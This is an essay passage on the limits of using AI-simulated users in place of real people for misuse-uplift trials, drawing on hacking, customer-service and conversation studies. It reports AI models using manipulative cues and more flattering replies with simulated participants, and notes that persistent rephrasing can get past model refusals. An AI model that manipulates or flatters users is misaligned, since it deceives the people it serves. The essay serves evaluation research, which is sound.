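These trials are already out of date, because their participants used models from 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same hacking challenges to newer AI agents, which solved each one in under an hour with simple instructions, at a total cost of less than $20. No novices took part, so the study doesn't measure uplift, but the result is alarming because people with 2025 chatbots had mostly failed at the harder challenges after up to eight hours.

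The user's skill may now matter less on some computer tasks. If an agent can do everything after one simple request, a simulated user who is more skilled than real users will hardly change the result. In a laboratory, though, a person still has to do the work by hand, and a simulated novice that only writes text can't make physical mistakes.

### A simulated novice who knows too much

Developers have a strong incentive to simulate uplift trials. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

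The difficulty is that a novice in the control group has no AI, whereas a simulated novice is itself an AI model. A researcher can instruct it to behave like someone who has never studied the subject, but it still has the knowledge. Suppose this raises its success rate without help a great deal and its success rate with help only slightly:

| | Without AI | With AI | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
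| Real novices | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Simulated novices | 28% | 32% | 4 points |

AI triples the real novices' success rate but seems to make almost no difference to the simulated novices' rate. A company that relied on the simulation could release a dangerous model, believing that it added little to what people can already do.

The problem would be easy to overlook, because the simulated novices are only 2 points too successful when they have AI. The simulation would look excellent to a researcher who checked only that group. The error is in the control group, which a researcher interested in AI might think about least.

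One remedy is to use real people for the control group. Subtracting the real baseline of 10% from the simulated 32% gives an uplift of 22 points, close to the true 20. A new model doesn't change what real novices can do without AI, so researchers could reuse a human baseline for several models if the tasks stayed the same. METR considers the baseline one of the main benefits of the laboratory trial because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI.

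This remedy works only if simulated novices use AI as real novices would, and they may not. A simulated novice with an AI assistant is two language models talking to each other, which may be closer to Zhang and colleagues' test of AI alone than to their test of people using AI. If simulated novices used the assistant expertly and succeeded 60% of the time, the estimated uplift over the human baseline would be 50 percentage points instead of 20. A simulated uplift trial can therefore overstate or understate the uplift, depending on which group's success rate is further off.

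People make similar mistakes when they imagine novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked biology experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict the laboratory results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecasters overestimated both groups, and the AI group by much more.

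### Simulated users who check the facts

Several studies have compared simulated users of AI systems with real ones. Most of the tasks were harmless, such as returning a purchase, so applying the results to fraud or to novice offenders is an inference.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that simulated users know too much. Huang took 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and had language models write the user's next message. Among the real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

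The simulator seemed to respond to whether the chatbot was right. The next table shows how often real and simulated users pushed back, depending on whether another language model judged the chatbot's position correct.

| What the chatbot did | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's correct belief | 7.2% | 16.2% |
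| Endorsed the user's incorrect belief | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In the last row, the simulator often disputed the belief it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the real user had a mistaken theory about black holes and repeated it when the chatbot agreed. The simulated user instead explained why the theory was wrong.

A simulated novice who did this in an uplift trial would catch many of the AI's errors. The novices in the laboratory trial received many wrong answers, and people new to a subject usually can't tell which answers are wrong. A simulated fraud victim who did the same would object to a scammer's false claims more often than a real person would, making the scam look less dangerous than it is.

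Huang told the simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown. This reduced the influence of correctness by about a quarter, mostly because the simulator corrected its own beliefs less often. It still disputed incorrect challenges about as much as before. Giving it examples of real users' replies didn't make it more sensitive to whether the chatbot agreed with it.

Other simulators reacted to disagreement more as people did. Claude Opus 5.5's reaction was roughly as strong as people's, with pushback after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, but it pushed back far too often overall. The study is limited because a language model judged what counted as pushback and the chatbot's challenges were not randomly assigned. Still, the large differences between simulators are a good reason to test each one separately.

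### Simulated users who make the task easier

A cooperative user can also help an AI system succeed. On the customer-service tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the same AI agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. About 29% of real customers' messages were short, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often.

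The simulated users' habits would probably affect a misuse study too. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed at least three further attempts. In the customer-service tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Huang also found that simulated users rarely left a conversation, whereas real users often did. A simulated offender that readily changed its approach could get past refusals that would make a real novice give up, so a model's safeguards would look weaker than they are.

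Newer and more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users, and neither were four models trained specifically for this. In a small test, the researchers gave the simulator instructions based on the differences they had found. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The choice of simulator can change the result by itself. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the AI agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. Across 115 shopping tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. That difference of about 9 points is more than twice the uplift measured with the simulated novices in the example above. If two AI systems are tested with different simulators, a difference in their scores could therefore come from the simulators rather than the systems.

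Seshadri and colleagues also had people attempt 18 of the tasks, spanning six levels of difficulty. Across those levels, the agent had succeeded an average of 50% of the time with simulated users, and it succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans. These averages are close, but the gap was much larger at two of the levels. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

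Chance could explain part of the first error. The researchers sorted the tasks using five simulated runs of each, and an agent that succeeds at a task one time in five on average will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second error, because the agent averaged about 68% across all the shopping tasks, so a group of tasks that scored 60% would be expected to score slightly higher on a second try. The first error is more worrying for misuse research, because a real novice might sometimes complete a harmful task that a simulated novice always fails.

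The simulated users also matched some groups of people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users' results were further from the second group's. Fraud victims and offenders differ from the general population, so a simulator that matched the average customer could still match them poorly.

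### Conversations that depend on trust

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended conversation, which is closer to how a scam unfolds. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models about subjects such as their values and emotional wellbeing, then rank the models. GPT-4o simulated each person from their background and stated values.

When the twins held their own conversations, their overall preferences for the four models correlated with people's at 0.98, and they ranked the models in the same order as people did. This is useful, but a high correlation is fairly easy to reach with only four models. When the twins instead read the real people's conversations, the correlation was 0.99, but they reversed the top two models.

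The twins were poor at predicting individuals. After holding their own conversations, they picked their human counterpart's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they read the person's real conversations, this rose to 40.1%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so people's inconsistency doesn't explain most of the gap.

The order of presentation also strongly affected the twins' rankings. They ranked the first model they saw as the best 44.9% of the time and the last model only 7.2% of the time, whereas people slightly preferred the last. Randomising the order kept this bias from ruining the overall ranking, but it would still make many individual predictions wrong.

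The AI models also gave the twins replies that were more opinionated, specific and flattering than those they gave people, much as Gemini used more manipulative cues with simulated participants. The twins were far more agreeable than people and tended to avoid sensitive subjects such as abortion. GPT-4o is now old, and Kirk and colleagues point out that better methods of simulating users exist.

On a 10-point scale of how much users treated the AI as a friend, people averaged 2.2 and the twins 4.4. People became slightly warmer after the AI had been warm to them, but the twins were friendly from the first message, and the AI's warmth did not make them friendlier. This difference would be especially serious in a simulated romance scam, where a scammer who spent a week winning a twin's trust would seem to gain nothing from the effort.
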